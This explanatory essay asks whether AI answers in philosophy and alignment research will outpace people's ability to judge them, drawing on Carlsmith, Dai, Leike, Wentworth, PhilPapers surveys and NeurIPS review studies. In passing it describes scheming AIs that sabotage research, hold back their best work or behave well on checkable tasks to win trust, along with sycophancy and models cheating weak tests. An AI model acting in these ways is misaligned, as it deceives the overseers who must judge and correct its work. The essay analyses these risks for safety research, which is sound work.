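# Whether AI progress will outrun people's ability to judge AI answers in philosophy and research

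## The question and the argument for concern

An evaluation gap is the extent to which the difficulty or volume of AI systems' answers exceeds people's ability to tell which answers are good. The gap is small for most everyday uses of AI because somebody can run the code or try the recipe. It could become large in philosophy and in areas of research where people judge results mainly by thinking about them. Several writers on AI safety believe that AI systems may soon answer such questions faster than anyone can sort the good answers from the bad, and that people will act on the answers anyway. Whether they are right depends on several separate claims, some better supported than others.

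Suppose someone asks a capable AI system whether a theorem is true, whether a drug lowers blood pressure, what a person should do in Newcomb's problem (a puzzle about a choice that someone has already predicted), and whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. The system answers all four fluently and gives reasons.

The theorem is the easiest to check. If the AI writes its proof in a formal language, a fairly small program called a proof checker can confirm that every line follows from earlier ones. The person who asked must still make sure that the formal statement expresses the theorem she had in mind, but she doesn't need to be nearly as good a mathematician as the AI. Testing the drug takes more time and money. Researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo and compare the groups. If the AI predicted a fall in blood pressure and a large, careful trial finds none, the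 AI was probably wrong, however good its reasoning looked.

Nothing comparable exists for Newcomb's problem. No experiment bears on it, and philosophers who know all the standard arguments still disagree. A reader can look for holes in the AI's argument and come to a view, but cannot later check that view against a known answer.

Whether the next AI system is safe is a factual question, and releasing the system might well answer it. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. They have to study stand-ins instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the advanced system. They cannot test that judgement, at least not before the release.

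Ground truth is a known correct answer against which people can score other answers. The proof checker and the drug trial both supply something close to it. Newcomb's problem is a contested question, meaning that qualified people disagree and share no method for settling it. The safety question has a ground truth, but people will learn it too late to use it. Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the same is true of forecasts of the far future. The future will turn out one way or another, but people who have to evaluate a forecast today cannot see which.

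### How people train and supervise AI systems

A language model first learns to predict very large amounts of text. Developers then adjust it to give more useful answers, and one of the main ways is to train it on human approval. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict those marks, and developers adjust the first model towards answers that the second scores highly.

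Where developers have ground truth, they can reward a model for writing a proof that a proof checker accepts or a program that passes its tests. These rewards have flaws too (a model may learn to cheat a badly written test), but they don't depend on a rater's opinion. Training on approval rewards whatever raters believe is a good answer, which makes little difference when the raters are right.

Alignment is the project of making AI systems do what people want. Carlsmith writes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that the first aim should be AIs that follow instructions and do not go rogue. Alignment researchers look for ways to achieve this and ways to tell whether they have worked, so the fourth question above is part of alignment research. Researchers worry most about scheming, a failure in which an AI pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate.

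Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people supervise work they could not judge alone. For example, an AI might break a long argument into small claims that a person can check one at a time, or two AIs might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Another approach relies on generalisation, which is how a model trained on one kind of task behaves on another. Developers train and test an AI on tasks where they have ground truth, and if it does well, they trust it on tasks somewhat beyond those.

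### Six premises

With these terms in place, the argument for concern runs as follows.

1. Some questions that matter have no test, and no agreed method, that would settle them.
2. People cannot reliably judge answers to these questions when the answers are above their own level.
3. An AI trained on human approval gives answers that win approval, whether or not they are right.
4. Neither assisted judging nor trust carried over from checkable tasks makes up for this.
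5. AI answers arrive faster than human judgement can improve.
6. Decisions that are hard to undo will rest on these answers.

If all six hold, then some decisions that are hard to undo will probably rest on wrong answers that nobody recognised as wrong.

Several people have argued for different parts of this concern. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has argued the philosophical side for many years. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he wrote that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many hard philosophical questions. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes these essays in his own name, focuses on alignment research. He worries most about the part he calls conceptual research, where neither experiment nor formal proof helps much. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government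 body, focus on undetected errors. They argue that AI systems could produce an overall safety assessment that is persuasive and passes human review but is badly wrong. Such an assessment combines many pieces of evidence to estimate how likely the next system is to be safe.

The three disagree about how bad things are. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, partly because AIs could first do a great deal of experimental research, which people can check, and so improve the tools for judging the rest. Dai is much gloomier, and says in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that humans cannot safely oversee powerful AIs at all.

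### How the premises depend on each other

The first premise requires only that some important questions are like Newcomb's problem or the safety of the next system, and few people would deny that. Carlsmith gives the example of manipulation. Highly capable AIs will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing a person are acceptable, in situations unlike any that people have met, and philosophers have no well-developed account of what separates manipulation from acceptable influence. The AI often couldn't ask people, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or the way the AI put the question might steer the answer.

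The argument depends much more on the second premise. People often misjudge things without disaster, and a large group of judges can average out random mistakes, but not a mistake that most of them share. Bowkis and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of fuzzy task, meaning a task without clear criteria for success. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can state the exact criteria. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise only when human judgement of the result is also systematically flawed.

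In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared AI philosophy with image generators, which at the time kept drawing hands with six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers had quick feedback on whether they were fixing it. He saw no equally easy way to recognise bad philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, the pen name of the ethics writer Matthew Adelstein, takes nearly the opposite view in *Can AI do philosophy?* He thinks people can generally recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, one of the most admired moral philosophers of the last century, is doing very good work than to write at his level. Both could be partly right. People can recognise a strong philosopher without knowing whether his conclusion is true, and they need to know that when a decision rests on the conclusion.

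Premise 3 is a concern because of premise 2. If raters could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, training an AI to win their approval would be a decent way of training it to be right. Even when they can't, an AI trained on approval will be right wherever raters reward being right, so premise 3 doesn't imply that the AI is usually wrong. But Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes that remain after this kind of training to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, because the raters marked down the ones they noticed.

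The fourth premise rules out two possible solutions, scalable oversight and generalisation. It is the premise that new experiments could most easily overturn, and it is not settled either way. Success on measurable work does not refute it. For example, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers automated researchers' work on ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. But that extrapolation is untested, so the warning is not evidence that automated researchers would fail at such research.

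Premise 5 introduces speed. If AI answers improved slowly, people might have time to learn how to judge them, as they have learned to judge work in many sciences. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) describes philosophy as painfully slow, with some problems still open after hundreds or even thousands of years of effort. Dai has more hope for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical questions are and what makes reasoning about them good, because understanding it might let people tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones. But he guesses that reaching that understanding could take at least several decades. Bentham's Bulldog expects AI philosophy to move quickly because it doesn't have to wait for laboratory work. He offers this as a reason for optimism, and it may be one for the quality of AI philosophy. But it also makes the results harder to judge, because the experiments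 that would have slowed the work down would also have caught some of its errors.

Without premise 6 there would be much less to worry about. Carlsmith observes that people constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether some everyday remark was dishonest, and carry on with their lives. Even serious mistakes can usually be corrected. When a commenter asked Dai why bad philosophy from AIs should be worse than bad economic policy from AIs, Dai similarly conceded that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. The argument therefore depends on decisions that cause permanent harm if they are wrong. Deploying a dangerous AI in the belief that it is safe could be one. Carlsmith also mentions early decisions about settling space and about global governance once AI has transformed the world.

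Someone who flatly rejected any one of the six premises could reject the argument. Most of the premises are matters of degree, though, so evidence is more likely to weaken one than to refute it. For instance, if people can judge answers a little above their own level, the gap opens later and they have more time to prepare, which also counts against premise 5.

The argument also assumes that the answers will be wrong reasonably often, which the list leaves out. If an AI had solved Newcomb's problem, people's inability to confirm the solution would not by itself do harm. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and he thinks AIs that fell short would still probably come closer than humans do. The 60% is a personal estimate, and it is hard to see what observation would change it much.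 But his second point is serious, because people who don't rely on AIs for these answers will rely on human philosophers and researchers, who also make mistakes that nobody catches. The argument therefore has to compare AI errors with human ones. Bowkis and colleagues grant that human research contains undetected errors, but claim that the errors in AI-generated research will be systematically harder to spot.

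### No deceitful AI required

The argument for concern doesn't depend on AIs lying. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI that starts the research is not scheming, and argue that the research could still go badly wrong. Carlsmith also sets scheming aside for much of his essay, to understand the other ways to fail on their own terms. One of these is sycophancy, where the AI's answers play to the biases of whoever evaluates them. Another is what he calls cluelessness, where people can't tell what to make of an answer.

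He gives the example of an employer who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch every innocent mistake and still miss a bug that the employee hid on purpose. Reviewers of an AI that isn't scheming have the advantage of facing only innocent mistakes, but according to premises 2 and 3, that advantage is not enough. If the raters who trained the AI and the reviewers who check it share a blind spot, both groups can miss a mistake that neither a human nor the AI tried to hide, and a perfect lie detector would not find it either.

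Setting scheming aside still leaves room for some bad behaviour, because Bowkis and colleagues define scheming so that an AI can occasionally cheat on a particular test without counting as a schemer. Neither they nor Carlsmith think scheming is unlikely enough to ignore. A scheming AI could sabotage research or hold back its best work. It could also behave well on checkable tasks in order to earn trust on the others, which would make the second way out in premise 4 much less safe.

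## What makes an answer hard to check

The first premise of the argument for concern is that no test or agreed method can settle some important questions. Newcomb's problem seems to be a clear example. But people call answers "hard to check" for at least five different reasons, and not all of them support the premise.

### Five reasons that are easy to confuse

Experts may disagree about an answer only because nobody has done the work to check it yet. For example, two psychologists who disagree about whether a published finding is real can repeat the experiment with many more people, and the result ought to bring them closer together.

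In other cases no method would settle the question, however much work people did. Newcomb's problem is one example. People can still nearly all agree on the answer to such a question. Few philosophers doubt that there is a world outside one's own mind, although no experiment could prove it, because the experiment could be part of an illusion.

A method for checking an answer may also exist but take too long or cost too much. Carlsmith mentions business strategies. A company could follow one for years to see whether it made money, but its managers have to choose now. A check can also be dangerous. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback, since the most direct way to learn what something does is to release it in full. Checking whether the next AI system is safe involves this trade-off.

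Fourth, human judgement may err consistently in one direction. Bentham's Bulldog notes that people often neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture it. If an AI's answer treated harm to a million people as only slightly worse than harm to a thousand, most reviewers might think this was about right, and asking more reviewers wouldn't help.

Experts can also all be wrong together even when a good test is available. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled through. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced physicists to give it up. They had some reason to think light needed a medium, since they knew that sound and water waves do. But anyone who had checked a claim about the aether by asking the experts would have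 got the wrong answer.

Finally, a question may have no correct answer. If one person thinks coffee tastes better than tea and another thinks the opposite, neither has made a mistake that a better test would reveal.

Premise 1 requires questions that no method can settle, or at least not in time. Disagreement among experts is often a sign of such a question, but experts can also disagree about something they can test, as the psychologists do, or agree without a test, as most philosophers do about the external world. Consistent bias matters more for premise 2, the claim that people cannot reliably judge answers above their own level. If the questions had no right answers, the argument would be weaker, because it concludes that people will act on wrong ones.

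### Two ways of sorting tasks

Carlsmith sorts research domains into three kinds by how people evaluate the work. In what he calls "number go up" domains, researchers have a precise measure to improve, such as how well a language model predicts internet text.

In normal science, which Carlsmith takes to include mathematics, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was good or whether an explanation fits the rest of the data. He thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering such questions, because experiments keep correcting their ideas and because they have good methods for checking mathematics. Fields that lack these two aids seem weaker to him. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the brain, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments.

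That leaves conceptual research, where people think and argue about a question and come to a view, but never see the answer, or don't see it before they need it. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on what sort of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but physicists could check its mathematics and predictions, so it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense. Research can also stop being conceptual when somebody finds a way to test it.

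Bowkis and colleagues use two scales instead. The first, which they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, runs from crisp to fuzzy. On crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Deciding what a research paper implies is one of their fuzzy tasks. The second scale runs from easy to supervise to hard to supervise, and tasks that people systematically misjudge are at the hard end. They class writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people can give reliable feedback on it.

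The table below places six tasks in both schemes. Neither Carlsmith nor Bowkis and colleagues discuss all six, so some entries are interpretations.

| Task | Domain, following Carlsmith | Crisp or fuzzy, following Bowkis and colleagues | Easy or hard to supervise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce a model's errors in predicting text | Number to improve | Crisp | Easy |
| Prove a theorem | Normal science | Crisp | Easy |
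| Write readable prose | None, since it isn't research | Fuzzy | Easy |
| Say what an experiment implies | Normal science, if further experiments can test it | Fuzzy | Often hard |
| Forecast the world's population in 2100 | Conceptual research | Unclear | Probably hard |
| Solve Newcomb's problem | Conceptual research | Fuzzy | Unknown |

Proving a theorem and interpreting an experiment can both be normal science, but they fall at opposite ends of both scales. This contrast reflects two readings of the history of science. Carlsmith sees clear progress and much agreement among experts, and concludes that people are reasonably good at evaluating scientific work. Bowkis and colleagues see many poor judgements that later experiments corrected, well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Both readings could be right. People may judge science well when they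 get many attempts but rather badly when they get one, since a reviewer who must decide today what a single paper implies cannot use experiments that others will run later.

A population forecast is hard to place on the crisp–fuzzy scale because the definition of a crisp task combines two conditions. The forecast is crisp in that everyone knows what would make it correct, but nobody can verify it for decades, and experts may disagree in the meantime. Carlsmith's scheme handles this case more easily because he asks what people can check when they have to evaluate the work.

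Newcomb's problem has an "unknown" for a different reason. To show that human judgement of a task is systematically flawed, someone has to compare people's judgements with the right answers, and Newcomb's problem has no agreed right answer.

### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the closed box alone or take both boxes. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record guessed the player's choice. It put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and left the box empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows all of this except the predictor's guess.

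The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. Suppose it is right 99% of the time. A player who takes only the closed box can expect, on average, 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A player who takes both will usually find the closed box empty and can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, which is $11,000. The predictor doesn't even have to be very good. If it is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes, then taking one box has the higher average whenever

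*p* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000,

which is true for any *p* above 0.5005.

The case for taking both boxes starts from the fact that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the player does now can change whether the million is in the closed box. Taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't, so the player gains $1,000 either way. A friend who could see inside the closed box and wanted the player to get as much money as possible would always say to take both.

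The two sides disagree about what makes a choice rational. Supporters of taking one box treat the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box, and recommend the choice that goes with the best results. Supporters of taking both boxes count only what the choice causes. They often compare the problem to a medical one, in which a gene makes people like chewing gum and also gives them heart disease, while gum itself is harmless. Chewing gum is then evidence of heart disease, but giving it up would not protect anyone's heart. They think leaving the $1,000 behind is the same mistake as giving up gum to avoid heart disease.

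One-boxers reply that people who take both boxes end up poorer, which is odd if taking both is rational. Two-boxers answer that the predictor rewards irrational people. By the time a rational player arrives, they argue, the million is already missing, so she may as well take the $1,000.

If someone ran the game thousands of times with a good predictor, the one-boxers would leave with more money. Both sides already expect this, so the result would give neither a reason to change its mind. The two sides have no agreed way to decide which rule for choosing is rational, which fits Dai's claim that people understand the methods of philosophy poorly.

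### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report on a survey of professional philosophers they ran in 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. They invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. For each question, respondents could accept or lean towards one or more views.

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of the 1,071 people who answered the question on Newcomb's problem favoured taking one box, 39% favoured taking both, and about 30% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

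Some much older questions divided philosophers as badly. On the main theories of right and wrong, 32% favoured deontology, which is about duties, 31% favoured consequentialism, which is about outcomes, and 37% favoured virtue ethics, which is about character. On the nature of time, 27% thought there is an objective fact about which moment is "now" (the A-theory), and 38% thought "now" is more like "here" (the B-theory). They also split on whether some future AI systems will be conscious, with 39% accepting or leaning towards yes and 27% rejecting or leaning against it. But they widely agreed on some questions that no experiment could settle. For example, about 80% accepted that the external world is real and that people can know about it.

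Specialists in decision theory, the study of rational choice, have thought most about Newcomb's problem, and they agree about it more than other philosophers do. In *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis posted on an online forum, 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one.

Decision theorists may favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem more than other philosophers do because studying the problem helps them see the right answer, because people who already find the case for two boxes convincing are more likely to enter the field, or because their teachers persuaded them. One survey of forty-eight people is not enough to determine which explanation is correct. If taking both boxes is right, the specialists are mostly right and a reviewer should listen to them, but if taking one box is right, they are wrong more often than other philosophers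 and listening to them would make the reviewer's judgement worse. Someone would have to solve the problem first to know whether the reviewer should rely on them.

Another result bears more directly on premise 1. When the survey asked which philosophical methods are the most useful or important, 49% of respondents accepted or leaned towards intuition-based philosophy and 29% rejected or leaned against it. For experimental philosophy, which studies how people think about philosophical questions, 33% were in favour and 36% against. A philosopher could reject a method here and still think it has some use, but these answers suggest that philosophers disagree about how to find answers as well as about what the answers are. If they agreed on the methods, they could hope that more work with them would lead to agreement on the answers.

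Fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey, and it focused on people who publish in English and on questions from English-language philosophy. Bourget and Chalmers do not treat majority opinion among philosophers as a guide to the truth, because they think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

### Good arguments and true conclusions

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion often agree about the quality of the arguments for it. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer can check the calculation that favours one box and find no error, and a one-boxer can agree that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Each can accept that the other's argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises. But neither can consistently think both arguments are sound, because a sound argument also has true premises and therefore a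 true conclusion, and the two conclusions conflict. They disagree about the premise in each argument about what makes a choice rational.

Carlsmith thinks analytic philosophers, whose style of philosophy dominates English-speaking universities, agree to a reasonable extent about what counts as good work, such as a new and interesting argument or a forceful objection. People can use these standards to reject an AI's argument if its conclusion doesn't follow, if it uses a word in two senses, or if it overlooks a well-known objection.

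Bentham's Bulldog builds on this by suggesting that philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason and, as far as possible, not on whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. He makes an exception for conclusions so absurd that something must have gone badly wrong, such as that the Earth is flat. Teachers often grade student essays in much the same way.

But Carlsmith also sees how this might fail. An ideal Kantian, who bases morality on duty, might be no better or worse a philosopher than an ideal utilitarian, who bases it on everyone's wellbeing. Two AI systems could then both get top marks and recommend opposite things. He adds that philosophers don't completely agree about quality either, which he counts as a further reason for pessimism about relying on human evaluation.

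### Knowing without being able to check

Somebody might know an answer even if nobody can verify it. Bentham's Bulldog gives three examples of things he believes he knows but cannot verify directly. The first is that stars that have moved too far away for anyone to see still exist. The second is that a leprechaun did not appear in his bedroom two minutes ago, make a cup of soup and vanish. The third is that the universe is billions of years old, rather than five minutes old and only appearing older.

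These examples are convincing. Anyone who thinks people can only know what they can test has to say something like nobody knows whether the leprechaun was there, which would be very strange. The examples also suggest how people can know things they can't test. Astronomers have well-tested theories of stars, and nothing in those theories implies that a star disappears once it is too far away to see. Believing that it does would mean adding a rule for no reason.

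It is less clear that this helps with harder questions. Bentham's Bulldog also claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? He says one third. Other philosophers have read the same arguments and are just as confident that the answer is one half. Perhaps one side does know, but an outsider can't tell which from their confidence. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that people disagree about which hard questions philosophers have answered, and invites readers who reject this example to choose their own.

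People may have insight into some philosophical questions only because the answers depend on people. If moral facts are facts about what humans would value after careful reflection, it isn't surprising that humans know something about them. Bentham's Bulldog points out that this can't explain knowledge of everything, since some truths, such as whether the A-theory of time is correct, don't depend on anyone's attitudes.

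In the PhilPapers survey, 56% of philosophers said that there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, and under 4% said that there is none. They were judging their own profession, so their answers are weak evidence that the knowledge exists. Premise 1 can be true even if some philosophers do know the answers. Half of them may have the right answer to Newcomb's problem, but their knowledge would help with a decision only if the people making it could tell which half to believe.

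### Whether there is a right answer at all

A more radical possibility is that there is no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* called this plausible, and suggested that humans are just making things up based on their prior beliefs and their environment. The commenter allowed that people might still find a deep standard for good philosophy, much as they found that different ideas of computation were equivalent. Dai replied that he had also considered the possibility that there is no right way, and wished more people were studying it.

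Philosophical questions could have correct answers even if there is no correct way to do philosophy. For example, the B-theory of time could be true even if no way of thinking about time reliably led people to it. The argument for concern would be undermined if there were no fact to be right about, and philosophers disagree about which questions are like that.

The continuum hypothesis is a good example from mathematics of a question whose answer is hard to check. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and there are more real numbers (which include all the decimals) than whole numbers. The hypothesis says that no collection has a size in between. Mathematicians have shown that it can't be proved or disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. In the PhilPapers survey, 38% of the 478 people who answered the question thought the hypothesis is nevertheless definitely either true or false,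 and 29% thought it isn't. On ethics, 62% favoured moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and 26% favoured anti-realism.

Even if the anti-realists are right, an AI's answer to a moral question could rest on a false claim about the world, contradict itself, or lead someone to a view she would have rejected if she had understood it better. A reviewer might miss any of these mistakes. Another commenter on Dai's post argued that if philosophy has no right answers, people have more reason to decide which ways of thinking they endorse before they hand the questions to AI systems smarter than themselves, because there would be no correct approach for an AI to discover for them.

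The commenter who doubted that there is a correct way to do philosophy also said that humans are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. This supports premise 2 because it is a reason to distrust human reviewers of philosophy. The doubt about a correct method also doesn't extend to population forecasts or the safety of the next AI system, which have right answers even if people learn them too late.

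## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

According to premise 2, people cannot reliably judge answers above their own level. An obvious reply is that judging an answer takes much less skill than producing one. Someone who can't cook can still tell a good meal from a bad one, so perhaps someone who couldn't have done a piece of philosophy or research can still tell whether an AI did it well.

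### Where checking is easier

Factorisation is the standard example of a problem whose answer is easier to check than to find. Most people would need a while to find the two prime numbers that multiply to make 8,633, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them and see that the answer is right. The difference is far greater for larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, considers the product of two primes with 1,000 digits each. Checking the two primes takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on this difficulty.

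Formal proofs are similar, since a mathematician may need years to find a proof that a proof checker can confirm quickly. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples: a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, and a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but it takes little time to see whether the site works.

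In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) explained the thinking behind the alignment plan of OpenAI, the AI company where he then worked. The plan was to build an AI that would do most of the work of alignment research, while people concentrated on evaluating what it produced. This partly relies on evaluation being easier than generation, which he argued is true in many areas of life. For example, football fans can see which team is winning although they couldn't play at that level. Employers can review an employee's work in much less time than the work took, or reviews would be a waste of money.

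In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applied the principle to code. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if an AI points to a suspicious line, a person can decide fairly easily whether it contains a bug.

Leike also answered people who doubt that the principle holds for alignment research. He argued that if evaluating this research were no easier than doing it, a human who solved the alignment problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to solve it again. This is a good reply to someone who wants to leave alignment to human researchers, but it doesn't show that their work is easy to evaluate, and it may not be.

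He named some exceptions himself. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is somebody's signature. People who buy nutritional supplements can't measure what is in them without expensive equipment, and many supplements don't do what their labels claim.

### Where checking is harder

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that examples like factorisation are misleading. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that many NP problems are much harder to solve than to check, but this is only a claim about problems that are easy to check in the first place.

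Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops running. Writing one is trivial, since it can just print "hello" and end. But finding out whether someone else's long, complicated program will ever stop may be extremely difficult, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method can do this for every program.

Even with primes, an answer can be harder to judge than to produce. Anyone with a computer can make a large number that has exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes. Someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has exactly two. If the sender includes the primes, the check is easy. So it matters a great deal whether an answer comes with evidence that the checker can use.

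The difficulty of judging an answer also depends on what the person has to establish. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake. Guaranteeing that a paper contained no mistakes would be much harder. Reviewing is particularly hard in security, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one hole, while the reviewer has to look everywhere. Leike concedes that if people dare not run a program before they have reviewed it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw that somebody hid in it.

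Defenders of the principle reply that people don't have to accept work they can't follow. If a program is so tangled that nobody can tell whether it stops, the customer can send it back and ask for a clearer one. They also expect people to recognise most flaws once somebody points them out. This is a reasonable way to run a software project, but after the programmer has fixed every flaw the critics can find, the customer still doesn't know whether the program has others.

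Wentworth also argues that non-experts often don't know what to ask. Someone who pays for an app can see whether it runs, but may not think to ask how hard the code will be to change next year. This problem may be more common than everyday experience suggests, because people mostly pay for work whose important qualities they can see.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, is more worried about judges with a bad standard. In a comment on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, he asked readers to imagine that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, wanted to train an AI to say honestly whether the funder's belief in "AGI in 2050" was groundless. (AGI means AI that can do roughly anything a person can.) The funder could train the AI only on the funder's own material. It would also run an essay contest about its own mistakes, in which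 the judges always gave the prize to somebody who said AI was even less dangerous than the funder thought. Yudkowsky didn't see how anybody could use those judges' approval to train an AI with better views than theirs.

The example holds whether or not Open Philanthropy was mistaken. If the judges reliably prefer one kind of wrong answer, it doesn't help that judging essays takes less effort than writing them.

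Leike is right about answers that include the evidence needed to check them, such as a factorisation, and often right about a specific flaw that somebody has already found. Wentworth is right about claims that something never goes wrong, especially if somebody may be trying to hide an exception. The claim that the next AI system is safe to deploy is one of these, because it covers every situation the system will meet.

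Pointing out a flaw helps people judge an argument only if they agree that it is a flaw. In Newcomb's problem, each side thinks it has already pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Leike reports similar disagreement in alignment, where researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress. He also leaves open how much easier it is to evaluate an answer than to produce one when people get no feedback from the real world.

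Premise 2 depends on whether people can judge AI answers well enough to act on them, not on whether judging is easier than producing, so none of these examples quite settles it. Checking a new proof in advanced number theory by hand is easier than finding it, but most people still can't do it. It helps to look at how well experts judge.

### How consistently experts judge

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, had two committees separately review the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. About half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. The committees disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

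Leike finds the same experiments encouraging. A paper may take more than 1,000 hours to write, and he estimates that its reviewers spend a total of about 12 hours on it, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time.

An example with rounded numbers shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100, and they disagree about 24. Each must then have accepted 12 papers that the other rejected. They both accepted 13 papers and both rejected 63. They agree about 76 papers, but each rejected almost half of the papers that the other accepted.

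If two committees each accepted 25 of 100 papers at random, they would still agree on 62 or 63 papers on average, because both would reject most of them, but they would accept only about 6 of the same ones. The reviewers in the example do clearly better than that. However, most of their agreement is about which papers to reject, and someone who wants to rely on a piece of research needs to know which to accept.

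Much of the disagreement at NeurIPS is probably random, and a conference could reduce it by using more reviewers. But two committees that agreed more often wouldn't necessarily choose better papers, since both might favour fashionable topics.

Order effects in philosophy are harder to dismiss as noise. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, varying which puzzle people read first. Some were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody turns it onto a track where it will kill one, or pushes a man into its path.

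The order changed the philosophers' verdicts about as much as it changed everyone else's, though it should not matter to a careful judge. It also affected which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue did no better than the rest.

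A review's organiser can deal with this bias by showing the cases to different reviewers in different orders. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman could detect it only because they could vary the order and compare the groups. Their method won't find a bias that affects every philosopher in the same way under all conditions, and premise 2 is mostly about biases of this kind.

A well-known early test of language models addressed a slightly different question, whether people could tell a philosopher's answers from a model's. Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking out the good ones. People then tried to find Dennett's answer among the five.

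The 25 experts on Dennett's work identified his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time, and the researchers had expected the experts to manage about 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. The 98 ordinary participants were asked to spot the answer by a human philosopher, which sounds easier, but their results were close to guessing.

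GPT-3 is very old by the standards of AI, so the 51% result is weak evidence of how experts would do today. The test also measured whether people could recognise an author, and an answer that isn't by Dennett could still be good philosophy. The result does suggest that sounding like a particular philosopher is poor evidence of thinking like him, since hardly anyone would say GPT-3 reasoned as well as Dennett.

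### Experts grading AI research

Kirgis and colleagues tested current judgement more directly. They found two research teams whose NeurIPS submissions were not yet public, and gave each submission's central question to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use the internet by itself. The agent could not look up the answer, and the people who graded the paper it wrote had spent months on the same question.

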